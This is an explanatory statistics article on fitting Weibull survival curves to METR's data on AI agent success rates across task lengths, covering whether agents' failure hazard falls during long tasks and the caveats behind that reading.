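# Weibull survival models and the question of falling failure risk in AI agent tasks

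## How can failing a task be treated as a survival problem?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death after a diagnosis, a light bulb's failure or a radioactive atom's decay. It estimates what share of a group survives past a given time and whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant over time. In the Weibull model, a standard tool of reliability engineering, one number, the shape parameter, determines which of these three patterns the risk follows. Since 2025, researchers have applied these methods to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task on a computer over many steps, running commands and writing files.

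Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. This decline can be treated as risk that accumulates over the course of the work. The practical question is then whether an agent that has come through the first hours of a long project is more or less likely to go wrong in the next hour than it was at the start. If the risk stays level, success rates on very long tasks collapse, but they hold up far better if it falls. Model fits published in 2026 pointed to falling risk for every agent, though whether that interpretation is right depends heavily on what the underlying data contain.

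### The tasks and the 50% horizon

The data come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine-learning research, cybersecurity and general reasoning for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples.

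Each of these durations is the task's *human time* (t), the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR paid professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to make timed attempts at the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it had no usable attempts, it used an expert's estimate. That first release of data is called TH1.0. METR (2026) published its successor, TH1.1, in January. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1.0. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of the data, that the human time is an expert's estimate for 29% of the TH1.1 tasks.

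Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's current procedure. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance and counts anything below it as a failure, so an agent gets no credit for partial progress that falls short of the threshold.

From these results METR estimates a *success curve*, S(t), the probability that a given agent completes a task of human time t. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the logarithm of human time, which works out as

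S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls, and T50, the *50% horizon*, is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The 80% and 99% horizons, T80 and T99, are the human times at which the fitted rate is 80% and 99%.

The 50% in T50 reflects differences between tasks at least as much as luck within a run, so an agent's outcome on a given task of that length need not be a coin flip. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a T50 of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, this agent succeeds every time on around a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

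Kwa and colleagues found that T50 grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged task suite as already "nearly saturated". METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

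These horizons apply to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and automatically scorable. For OpenAI's own research work, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an estimated success rate of 46% in October on tasks that take a human two to four hours. That would put the 50% success horizon at a few hours, far below sixteen.

### Survival and hazard

To bring in survival analysis, imagine that each run has a breaking point: the amount of human work the agent gets through before it makes an error from which it never recovers. Call that amount X. The survival function is the probability that the breaking point lies beyond t,

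S(t) = P(X > t)

and if an agent completes a task exactly when its breaking point lies beyond the end of the task, this is the same thing as the success curve. It starts at 1 and can only go down.

The *hazard*, h(t), is the risk of failing in the next moment of human time, given no failure so far. In symbols it is the rate at which the curve drops, divided by its current height:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), and so S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

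Hazard is calculated over the runs that are still surviving, so a success curve can flatten while the hazard stays constant. Suppose 100 runs start and a tenth of the survivors fail every hour. Ten fail in the first hour, nine in the second, and about eight in the third. The curve flattens because fewer runs are left to fail, but each surviving run still has a one-in-ten chance of failing in the next hour. A flattening success curve is therefore evidence of falling risk only if it flattens faster than it would under a constant hazard.

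### A half-life for agents

Why would an agent's hazard have any simple form at all? In the summary that accompanied the original study, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the researchers remarked that agents seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skill for single steps. That observation suggests a chain. Suppose a task consists of N subtasks, each taking a human the same time d, and suppose the agent passes each one with probability q, whatever happened before. It completes the task only if it passes all of them, which happens with probability q^N. A task of human time t contains t/d subtasks, so

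S(t) = q^(t/d) = exp(−λt), where λ = −ln(q)/d

Substituting this into the definition of the hazard gives λ at every t. A chain of independent, equally risky steps has a *constant hazard*, and the probability of success falls exponentially with task length. If each step takes ten minutes and the agent has a 95% chance of passing it, the agent completes a one-hour task 74% of the time, a two-hour task 54% of the time and a four-hour task 29% of the time.

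In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), Toby Ord proposed that METR's data roughly follow an exponential survival curve, which means that an agent's risk of failure stays constant as it works. He drew exponentials over METR's published results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's curves overall, better for some agents and worse for others. The S-shape in METR's charts does not favour METR's formula over his, because an exponential also traces an S-shape when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. His curve has one parameter per agent, while METR's has two. He argued that when two curves fit equally well, we should put more belief in the simpler one, and that exponential decay is the simplest survival curve. Any other curve implies that the risk changes systematically during the work, and Ord saw nothing in the data that required this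 extra assumption.

If an agent's failure rate λ is constant, T50 is a half-life equal to ln(2)/λ. However much work the agent has done without failing, it has an even chance of getting through another T50. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time has a one-in-four chance of completing two days' work. Horizons at other success rates follow from T50 alone. T99, for instance, is about one seventieth of T50, or about 50 seconds for an agent with a half-life of an hour. A constant failure rate would also suggest that long tasks are sequences of steps in which failing any one step causes the whole task to fail, and that agents are poor at repairing earlier mistakes.

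The mechanism is less certain. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs and attributed 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. They also found that o1 adapted to mistakes much better. An agent that recovers from some errors can still have a constant hazard, with λ as the rate of errors it fails to repair, but the exponential shape of the survival curve alone is weak evidence about how agents fail.

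Ord offered a numerical check of the constant hazard model, under which T80/T50 must equal ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, for every agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data he used, METR reported a T80 of 15 minutes and a T50 of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered that close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

There are two reasons to take the gap more seriously. First, Kwa and colleagues report in the current version of their paper that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25, all below the exponential's 0.32. The agents share the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, but together these ratios are still stronger evidence than a single figure. Second, a survival curve with a lower ratio drops sooner and then levels off more than an exponential with the same T50, as it would if the hazard were falling.

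However, Ord is comparing one fitted curve with another, so the ratio of 0.25 is not quite a measurement. One of the paper's main authors explained in a January 2026 note for METR that the two-parameter logistic curve does not fit its top and bottom separately, so the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon. In METR's formula, T80/T50 equals 4^(−1/β), so a ratio of 0.25 is equivalent to β = 1.

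The squaring rule can also be applied, crudely, to OpenAI's figures. Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and squaring that predicts 21% on tasks twice as long. OpenAI's estimate for four to eight hours is 35%. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring the first gives 5%. Success falls much more slowly than it would with a single half-life. But the tasks are very mixed. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for inference and serving, and Ord had warned in a footnote that mixing easier and harder tasks can produce a falling hazard in the aggregate even if the hazard is constant within each task. He presented the constant hazard as a rough regularity and a baseline, asked for formal tests against other curves, and changed his mind in 2026.

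### What the clock measures and what nobody recorded

Time in all these formulas is the time a human would take to do the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, and METR's curves don't take their running time into account. A hazard of 10% per hour therefore means 10% per hour of human working time, not a 10% chance that an agent fails during an hour of running. Similarly, a falling hazard would not show that agents become more reliable the longer they run.

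Human time is also an uneven scale for measuring risk. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took them into account, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, then climbs steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, the estimated risk per human minute will therefore look very low, regardless of what happens during a run.

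A more serious limit is that METR's data doesn't include the time of each failure. Researchers in a medical trial know the date of each death, but a row of METR's data holds only the agent, the task, the run, the task's human time and a pass or a fail. Statisticians call a similar situation current-status data, in which an inspector visits each machine once, at a date fixed beforehand, and notes only whether it still works. They can estimate a hazard from such visits if the machines inspected early and late are of the same kind, but in METR's data the short and long times come from different tasks.

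Treating task failure as a survival problem requires assuming that a task of human time t carries the same risk of failure as the first t of a longer task, which we can call the *prefix assumption*. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. Under the prefix assumption, it also survives the first hour of an eight-hour task 80% of the time, and half of those survivors make it through the other seven hours. The risk of failure therefore falls from 20% in the first hour to an average of about 9% in each later hour.

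Without that assumption, the risk could rise during the eight-hour task. The one-hour task includes reading the instructions, writing the code, checking it and submitting it, while the first hour of the eight-hour task may be mostly reading and planning, with few chances for a fatal mistake. If only 5% of runs go fatally wrong in that first hour, the agent must lose about 12% of the surviving runs in each later hour to end at the same 40% success rate. METR's records fit this account and the previous one equally well.

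In Ord's model, only the total length of the work matters, so it makes no difference whether an hour is treated as one piece or cut into shorter pieces, equal or unequal. METR's idea of a task fits poorly with this assumption. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because the work splits trivially into separate pieces. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The steps of such a task could still fail independently, as Ord's model requires, but there is little reason to expect its first hour to resemble a complete one-hour task.

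## How does a Weibull curve show whether the risk rises or falls?

An exponential curve has a constant hazard, so fitting one to METR's data can show how high the risk is but not whether it changes during a task. The Weibull model adds a second parameter that lets the risk rise or fall. The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced the model in a 1951 paper, according to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) describes it as the standard next step after the exponential in survival analysis.

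### Shape and scale

The *Weibull curve* gives the probability of completing a task of human time t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale, s, is a length of human time. At t = s the success rate is 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the shape. The shape, κ, is a plain number without units, and it determines the course of the risk. To see how, take −ln S(t), which is the total hazard accumulated up to t. For a Weibull curve this equals (t/s)^κ, and the hazard is the rate at which it grows:

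h(t) = (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1)

Human time t enters the hazard only as t raised to the power κ − 1, where κ is the shape. If κ is above one, the exponent is positive and the hazard rises with t. If κ is exactly one, t drops out and h(t) = 1/s, which is Ord's constant hazard. If κ is below one, the hazard falls. Each doubling of human time lowers the hazard by 24% when κ is 0.6 and by 35% when κ is 0.37, but raises it by 41% when κ is 1.5.

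Parts that wear out have shapes above one. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, describes a car's fuel pump with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of driving a year, 30% of these pumps fail within five years. By the same formula, 48% of the remaining pumps fail in the next five years, because they are worn by then.

Radioactive decay has a shape parameter of 1, so an atom that has lasted a million years is as likely to decay in the next second as a new atom of the same isotope.

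Shape parameters below one are typical of new parts. NIST describes an early period of several weeks to a few months when a new product's failure rate starts high and drops quickly. Hamilton (2026), who fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, links this pattern to the Lindy effect, the idea that having survived so far is a sign of robustness. But the failure rate in a batch of new parts can fall without any part getting sturdier, because the defective ones fail first.

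The risk in a single Weibull curve can only fall, stay constant or rise throughout. A product's failure rate often follows a bathtub curve instead, starting high, dropping to a level that holds for years, then rising as the product wears out. If an agent's risk fell while the agent became familiar with a task and rose once it began to lose track of its earlier work, the fitted κ would be a compromise between the two phases and would describe neither.

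The Weibull curve also has a theoretical argument behind it. If a machine fails as soon as any one of its many similar components fails, its lifetime approaches a Weibull distribution as the number of components grows. This argument applies poorly to agents, because a machine's components all run at the same time from the start, while the steps of a task mostly come one after another. For agents, the Weibull curve is better treated as a flexible description of the data than as a consequence of how they work.

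### The same T50 with three shapes

In terms of the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve becomes S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^κ). Solving for the human time T_p at which the success rate is p gives

T_p / T50 = (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ)

The ratio between any two horizons therefore depends only on the shape parameter κ. The table compares three agents with the same T50 but different values of κ. Ord gives a typical κ of about 0.6 for AI agents in Hamilton's fits, and a κ of 0.37 for humans.

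| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T80 as a share of T50 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| T99 as a share of T50 | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |
| Success at a tenth of T50 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at ten times T50 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Chance of lasting another T50 after lasting one | 50% | 70% | 82% |

The three curves cross at T50. The agent with the lowest shape does best on longer tasks and worst on shorter ones. All three agents have accumulated a total hazard of ln 2 by T50, because each has a 50% success rate there. An agent with a falling hazard must start with a higher hazard than the constant-hazard agent to have the same T50, so it accumulates more of that total early. In the first tenth of the time to T50, the agent with a constant hazard accumulates 10% of the total, the agent with a shape of 0.6 accumulates 25%, and the agent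 with a shape of 0.37 accumulates 43%.

So a lower shape isn't an improvement in itself, as Ord points out. Among three agents that each have a T50 of one hour, the one with the constant hazard is the best choice for six-minute jobs. For a ten-hour job, the agent with a shape of 0.37 is by far the best, though it still fails four times out of five.

The 99% horizons differ the most. With a T50 of one hour, T99 is 52 seconds at a shape of 1, about 3 seconds at 0.6 and 0.04 seconds at 0.37. No one can do a task in 0.04 seconds, so in practice an agent with a shape of 0.37 never reaches 99% on any task worth giving it.

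The bottom row of the table helps answer whether an agent that has completed the first part of a long project is less likely to fail in the next part. With a constant hazard, an agent that has lasted one T50 has a 50% chance of lasting another, the same as at the start. With a shape of 0.6, the chance is 70%. This calculation relies on the prefix assumption, because it treats a task of length T50 as the first half of a task twice as long.

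Ord's squaring rule also changes, because doubling a task's length multiplies the accumulated hazard by 2^κ and so raises the success probability to the power 2^κ instead of squaring it. An agent that succeeds on half of its one-day tasks would succeed on 25% of two-day tasks with a constant hazard (κ = 1), on 35% with κ = 0.6, and on 41% with κ = 0.37.

### Two meanings of λ

Hamilton writes the shape parameter as κ and Ord writes it as k. Many textbooks use λ for the scale s, so a larger λ means a longer life, but Hamilton and Ord use λ for the level of the hazard, so a smaller λ means a better agent. Confusingly, Hamilton also calls λ the scale parameter while describing it as the average hazard or basic error rate. Ord describes a change in λ as shrinking the hazard uniformly at all times.

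The mix-up is easy to make because there are two ways to write a Weibull curve, as *Continuous time hazards and survival analysis with Bambi*, a guide to a statistics package, explains. One version stretches or compresses time, which is what changing s does. The other multiplies the hazard:

S(t) = exp(−λt^κ), with λ = s^(−κ) and h(t) = λκt^(κ−1)

Halving this λ halves the hazard at every t, just as Ord describes, as long as κ stays the same.

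When κ differs between agents, comparing their λ values can mislead, because a changing hazard has no single average. The λ in this formula is the average hazard over the first unit of time, which is the first hour if the analyst measures in hours and the first minute if in minutes. For example, two agents with a T50 of one hour and shapes of 0.6 and 0.37 both have a λ of 0.69 when time is measured in hours. In minutes, the first has a λ of 0.06 and the second 0.15, so the second appears more than twice as error-prone. Some authors define λ as 1/s, which avoids this problem. T50 also avoids it and has the same meaning in every paper.

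NIST warns that β stands for the Weibull shape in some texts and for the scale in some software. METR uses β for the slope of a different curve.

### Fitting the curve to passes and failures

To fit a Weibull curve to one agent's results, an analyst needs to know how long each task takes a human and whether each run passed or failed. Each candidate pair of κ and s gives a predicted success probability p for every task. A passed run adds ln p to the pair's score, and a failed run adds ln(1 − p). The total is the log-likelihood, and the pair with the highest total fits best because it makes the observed passes and failures most probable.

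A fitted shape below one comes from unexpected failures on short tasks, unexpected successes on long ones, or both. Suppose an agent with a T50 of one hour fails a six-minute task and passes an eight-hour task. The probability of this combination rises as the shape falls, from about 0.03% with a constant hazard to 1.4% with a shape of 0.6 and 5.7% with a shape of 0.37. The probability of the opposite combination, a pass on the short task and a failure on the long one, falls from 93% to 77% and 58%.

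The same fit can also take the form of a regression. Taking logarithms of the Weibull formula twice gives

ln(−ln S(t)) = κ ln t − κ ln s

This equation is a straight line in the logarithm of human time, with slope κ. Its left-hand side is the *complementary log-log* function of the failure probability F = 1 − S, written ln(−ln(1 − F)). So fitting a Weibull curve to passes and failures is the same as regressing failure on log human time with a complementary log-log link. The link is the function that turns a probability into the quantity the line predicts.

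Jewell (2005), in *Correspondences between Regression Models for Complex Binary Outcomes*, explains that any regression model for an unobserved failure time implies a regression model for whether the failure has happened by the time of inspection. An ordinary logistic regression on log time corresponds to a log-logistic survival curve. METR's curve can therefore also be read as a survival curve, though METR didn't choose it for that reason.

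The agent in the earlier example completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. The left-hand side of the equation is −1.50 at one hour and −0.09 at eight hours. It rises by 1.41 while ln t rises by 2.08, so κ is 0.68 and T50 is 5.3 hours. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete only 17% of eight-hour tasks. But the same two success rates could also come from eight-hour tasks in which the risk rises after the first hour. The *fitted shape*, meaning the κ that an analyst gets from many tasks of different lengths, describes how success differs between short and long tasks. It describes how the risk changes during one task only if the prefix assumption holds.

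According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR's tasks also fall into about 80 families, each containing between one and 20 fairly similar tasks. If every task counted equally, a single large family could distort the whole curve, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of a quarter, so the family counts as four tasks. In METR's own model, dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%. In the same note, METR tries a Weibull curve in place of its usual one. Hamilton's post doesn't mention weights.

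The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap. The analyst draws many new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and fits the curve to each to see how much the estimates vary. Repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way, so treating them as independent evidence about the effect of task length makes the intervals too narrow. METR draws task families first, then tasks within the families, then runs within the tasks. Hamilton drew individual samples and reports that drawing whole tasks gave similar intervals. He doesn't report drawing whole families, which would be a stricter check.

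None of these bootstraps accounts for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of single baseliner attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Random errors like these blur the difference between short and long tasks, which flattens the regression line and lowers κ. When METR tried a rough correction on Claude Opus 4.6, the Weibull curve's T50 fell by 39% and its T80 rose by 9%, which implies that κ rose from about 0.5 to about 0.66. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, but it shows that inaccurate task lengths can be part of the reason for a low fitted κ.

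### What a single inspection leaves out

With current-status data such as METR's, analysts know only whether each run's breaking point lies before or after the end of the task. A standard reliability test gives more information, because engineers run a batch of units for a fixed number of hours and record when each one fails. The only unknown failure times are those of the units still working at the end. If researchers ran a single eight-hour task 1,000 times and recorded the point in the work at which each failed run went wrong, they could draw the survival curve from zero to eight hours and see whether the hazard rose or fell. If they recorded only passes and failures, they would have just the success rate at eight hours, which is compatible with a hazard that rises, falls, stays constant or follows any other shape.

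Recording only whether an agent passed or failed, and not when it failed, therefore mostly loses information about the shape. If researchers already knew that the hazard was constant and wanted only its level, pass/fail results on tasks of length T50 would give them about 96% of the statistical information that recorded failure times would. To learn the shape, they have to compare tasks of different lengths.

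Pass/fail results are enough to estimate a survival curve without assuming a formula like Weibull's, but the estimate improves slowly as units are added. *Efficient Inference for Time-to-Event Outcomes by Integrating Right-Censored and Current Status Data* (2025) stresses how much estimates from such results differ from those based on recorded failure times. With recorded failure times, the error of the usual estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of units, so halving it takes four times as many units. With a single inspection of each unit, the error typically shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many. Assuming a Weibull curve restores the faster rate, but the estimate may be wrong if the true curve has a different form.

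Current-status methods also assume that the time of inspection is unrelated to the time of failure, as Jewell notes. METR's data may not meet this condition, because longer tasks may be riskier or safer than shorter ones from the first minute. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the confidence interval around κ, but they wouldn't remove this problem.

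## What shapes have been fitted to AI agents and to humans?

Gus Hamilton posted his Weibull fits to METR's data on 23 January 2026, and most later discussion of the agents' shape goes back to them. He fitted both a Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve to METR's records of passes and failures for AI agents and for human baseliners. When METR released new data, he reran the analysis with Claude Opus 4.5 included and reported on 3 February that his findings had hardly changed.

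### Hamilton's fits

Hamilton first fitted κ and λ separately for each agent, using only that agent's results. He then checked these estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the agents' parameters as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with the individual values. The fewer informative results an agent has, the more the model pulls its estimates toward the group average. He used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in each κ.

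κ was below one for all the agents and for the humans. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the human baseliners. Hamilton took this as good news for long tasks, interpreting it to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse.

Hamilton's range of κ for leading models, 0.6 to 0.9, implies very different success rates on long tasks. An agent with a κ of 0.9 succeeds on 0.4% of tasks ten times as long as its T50, compared with 6% for an agent with a κ of 0.6. At 0.9, each doubling of human time lowers the fitted hazard by only 7%, so the agent is hard to distinguish from one with a constant hazard, though an agent at 0.6 is clearly different.

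### Peto's paradox and the effect of capability

Hamilton framed his study with a cancer puzzle that goes back to the epidemiologist Richard Peto. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, so if every cell carried the same risk of turning cancerous, whales would die of cancer before reaching maturity. They don't, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct or suppress errors in their cells. Hamilton compared a model's size to body mass and the length of its tasks to lifespan, and asked whether larger models also become more resistant to failure the longer they operate.

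His answer was mostly no. Stronger models had a much lower λ, the overall level of the hazard, with a difference of several orders of magnitude between the oldest and newest models. But κ showed no clear relation to capability. He writes of model size, though his chart plots λ and κ against accuracy. The analogy fits the λ result better than the κ result, since a whale's advantage is a lower risk per cell, which is closer to a lower λ than to a lower κ.

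A falling λ is enough to produce the long rise in METR's horizons. In terms of λ, the 50% horizon is

T50 = (ln 2 / λ)^(1/κ)

If the shape parameter κ stays at 0.6, cutting λ to a tenth makes T50 about 46 times as long. Two such cuts make it about 2,000 times as long, which would turn a horizon of seven seconds into one of four hours.

After the February rerun, Hamilton noted that the λ of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had become similar to that of humans, while the human κ was still lower. He suggested that people are better at correcting their errors. However, because the shapes differ, how closely the λ values match depends on the unit of time.

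Hamilton warned that the risk of overfitting was high because he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data. An error in one parameter can hide an error in the other, because a curve with too low a κ and a suitably adjusted λ passes through nearly the same points in the middle of the data, where most of the information is. The problem is worst for early models, which fail almost everything beyond the shortest tasks and so leave few results to show how success declines. Hamilton considered the GPT-2 estimate probably uninterpretable. In TH1.0, all of GPT-2's 66 usable tasks are single steps that take a person seconds, and they belong to only five task families.

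These warnings also apply to the lack of a correlation between κ and capability. Noise in the estimates weakens any correlation. Hamilton compared the two curves for only 14 language models, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate trend could easily go undetected. Hamilton was also cautious about the result.

He also warned that human time and difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's data, and labelled his time variable "task time/difficulty" for that reason.

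### Ord gives up the constant hazard

On 4 February, the day after Hamilton's update, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard or a half-life, and that their hazard declines as a task goes on. He had treated the exponential model as the default unless evidence contradicted it, and he thought Hamilton had provided that evidence.

Ord was persuaded because the estimate of κ was significantly below one for every model. A better fit than the exponential's would not have persuaded him, since letting κ vary can only improve the fit or leave it the same, even if the true hazard is constant. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve's fit with that of METR's curve, not the exponential's, and the two fit about equally well.

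If the hazard were constant and the shape estimates were independent, all 14 would fall below one by chance about once in 16,000 times. But the estimates aren't independent, because the agents all attempted the same tasks. If a few short tasks happen to be hard for every agent, or a few long ones easy, they pull all the estimates down together. The agreement between agents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Much of the evidence for a falling hazard comes instead from the interval for each agent, and resampling whole task families might widen those intervals.

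Together, the estimates are good evidence that success on METR's tasks declines more slowly with task length than a single half-life would predict. Concluding that the risk of failure falls during a task also requires the prefix assumption, however many agents have a κ below one.

Ord describes the agents' shape values as clustered around 0.6, while Hamilton gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The difference matters because the top of Hamilton's range is close to Ord's old model. Part of the difference may come from the change in METR's data between January and February, because refits to the two releases differ by about as much.

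### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

Before Hamilton's fits included Claude Opus 4.5, Ord was quite sure that it would have a more human-like κ, because METR had given it a very long T50 but only an average T80. A low κ produces a wide gap between the two horizons. With METR's T50 of 4 hours 49 minutes, T80 would be about 44 minutes at a κ of 0.6 and about 14 minutes at the human κ of 0.37. Yet Hamilton's estimate of κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. Ord was puzzled and suggested that the data for any individual model might be too noisy.

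Later work supports Ord, but also points to a flaw in the horizons that had raised his expectations. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalised steep slopes by subtracting a term proportional to β² from the log-likelihood it maximised. This made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong agents, a shallower curve means a longer T50 and a shorter T80, so the penalty widened the gap that Ord had noticed. Removing it lowered the T50 of recent models by up to 20%.

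Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March note on modelling assumptions, had already tried a different statistical model on the TH1.0 data just after the Opus 4.5 results came out. Its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He cautioned that how he selected his data probably accounted for some of the increase.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's log-logistic curve to both public releases of the data. Its slopes β can be converted into approximate Weibull shapes κ by choosing κ so that the two curves have the same ratio of T80 to T50, which gives κ of about 0.82β. The conversion matches the curves at only two points, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it gives 0.50, the same shape that METR's direct Weibull fit implies. The table shows the converted shapes for the four strong agents in both releases and for the three newest agents, which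 are only in TH1.1.

| Agent | T50 in TH1.1 (Zhao) | κ from TH1.0 | κ from TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.6 hours | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | – | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | – | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | – | 0.55 |

Opus 4.5 is unremarkable in both releases, and its T50 is also unstable. For TH1.0, Zhao gets a T50 of 132 minutes, less than half of METR's figure. Zhao's analysis differs from METR's in several ways, such as keeping only tasks that the agent attempted at least twice, but the result is still inside METR's published interval, which starts at 109 minutes. In TH1.1 the T50 is again near five hours, but T80 in the same fit is about 52 minutes, so the gap between them is ordinary. The long T50 and average T80 that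 Ord set out to explain probably came largely from one particular fit.

The other agents' κ values also change between releases. Among the four agents in both releases, GPT-5 has the highest κ in TH1.0 and ties for the lowest in TH1.1. This could happen without any change in GPT-5, because the second release has a different set of tasks.

### The newest agents

The three newest agents in the table have the lowest shape parameters, which might look like a link between shape and capability, though Hamilton did not find one. Claude Opus 4.6's shape of 0.50 is about as close to the human value of 0.37 as it is to GPT-5's.

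METR's March note gives a more mundane explanation. METR's tasks all take a human less than about 30 hours, so few of them are far beyond the strongest agents, and the long end of those agents' curves is poorly constrained. The slope then depends heavily on the short end, where agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Such failures greatly reduce the log-likelihood. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the agent succeeds on only 90%, a shallower curve fits much better overall, even if it describes the longer tasks less well.

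As a test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. This strictly improved the agent's record, but its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, while its T80 almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The Weibull shape κ rose from about 0.5 to about 0.75. Removing failures on tasks of a few minutes or less can therefore move κ for the best agent in METR's data from one end of the usual range to the middle, with no change in its results on long tasks.

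A few long tasks can have a large effect too. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on METR's public machine-learning research problems, and when METR dropped all public tasks from the data, the model's T50 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on any of these tasks, and METR considered the high scores legitimate.

Neither METR's note nor Zhao's paper covers agents released after February 2026. The Weibull shape for these newer agents will probably be even harder to estimate, because METR's tasks are even easier for them.

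### One slope for every agent

If individual shapes are this noisy, it may be better not to estimate them. METR tried giving all agents the same logistic slope, so that they differ only in T50, and tested how well this predicted held-out results. For each agent and each of its roughly 80 task families, METR removed the agent's attempts on that family, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. Leaving out whole families matters because results on similar tasks would otherwise make the prediction too easy. METR ran the same test on other curves, including the Weibull and the usual logistic with a separate slope for each agent.

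The shared slope gave the best predictions, by squared error and by likelihood.

Suppose the agents' true slopes vary around their average with variance τ², and fitting a slope to one agent's results adds an error with variance σ². Using each agent's own fitted slope then gives an average squared error of σ². Using the common average for every agent gives an average squared error of about τ², because it ignores the real differences between agents. The common slope is therefore better when τ² is smaller than σ², that is, when the real differences between agents are smaller than the errors in measuring them.

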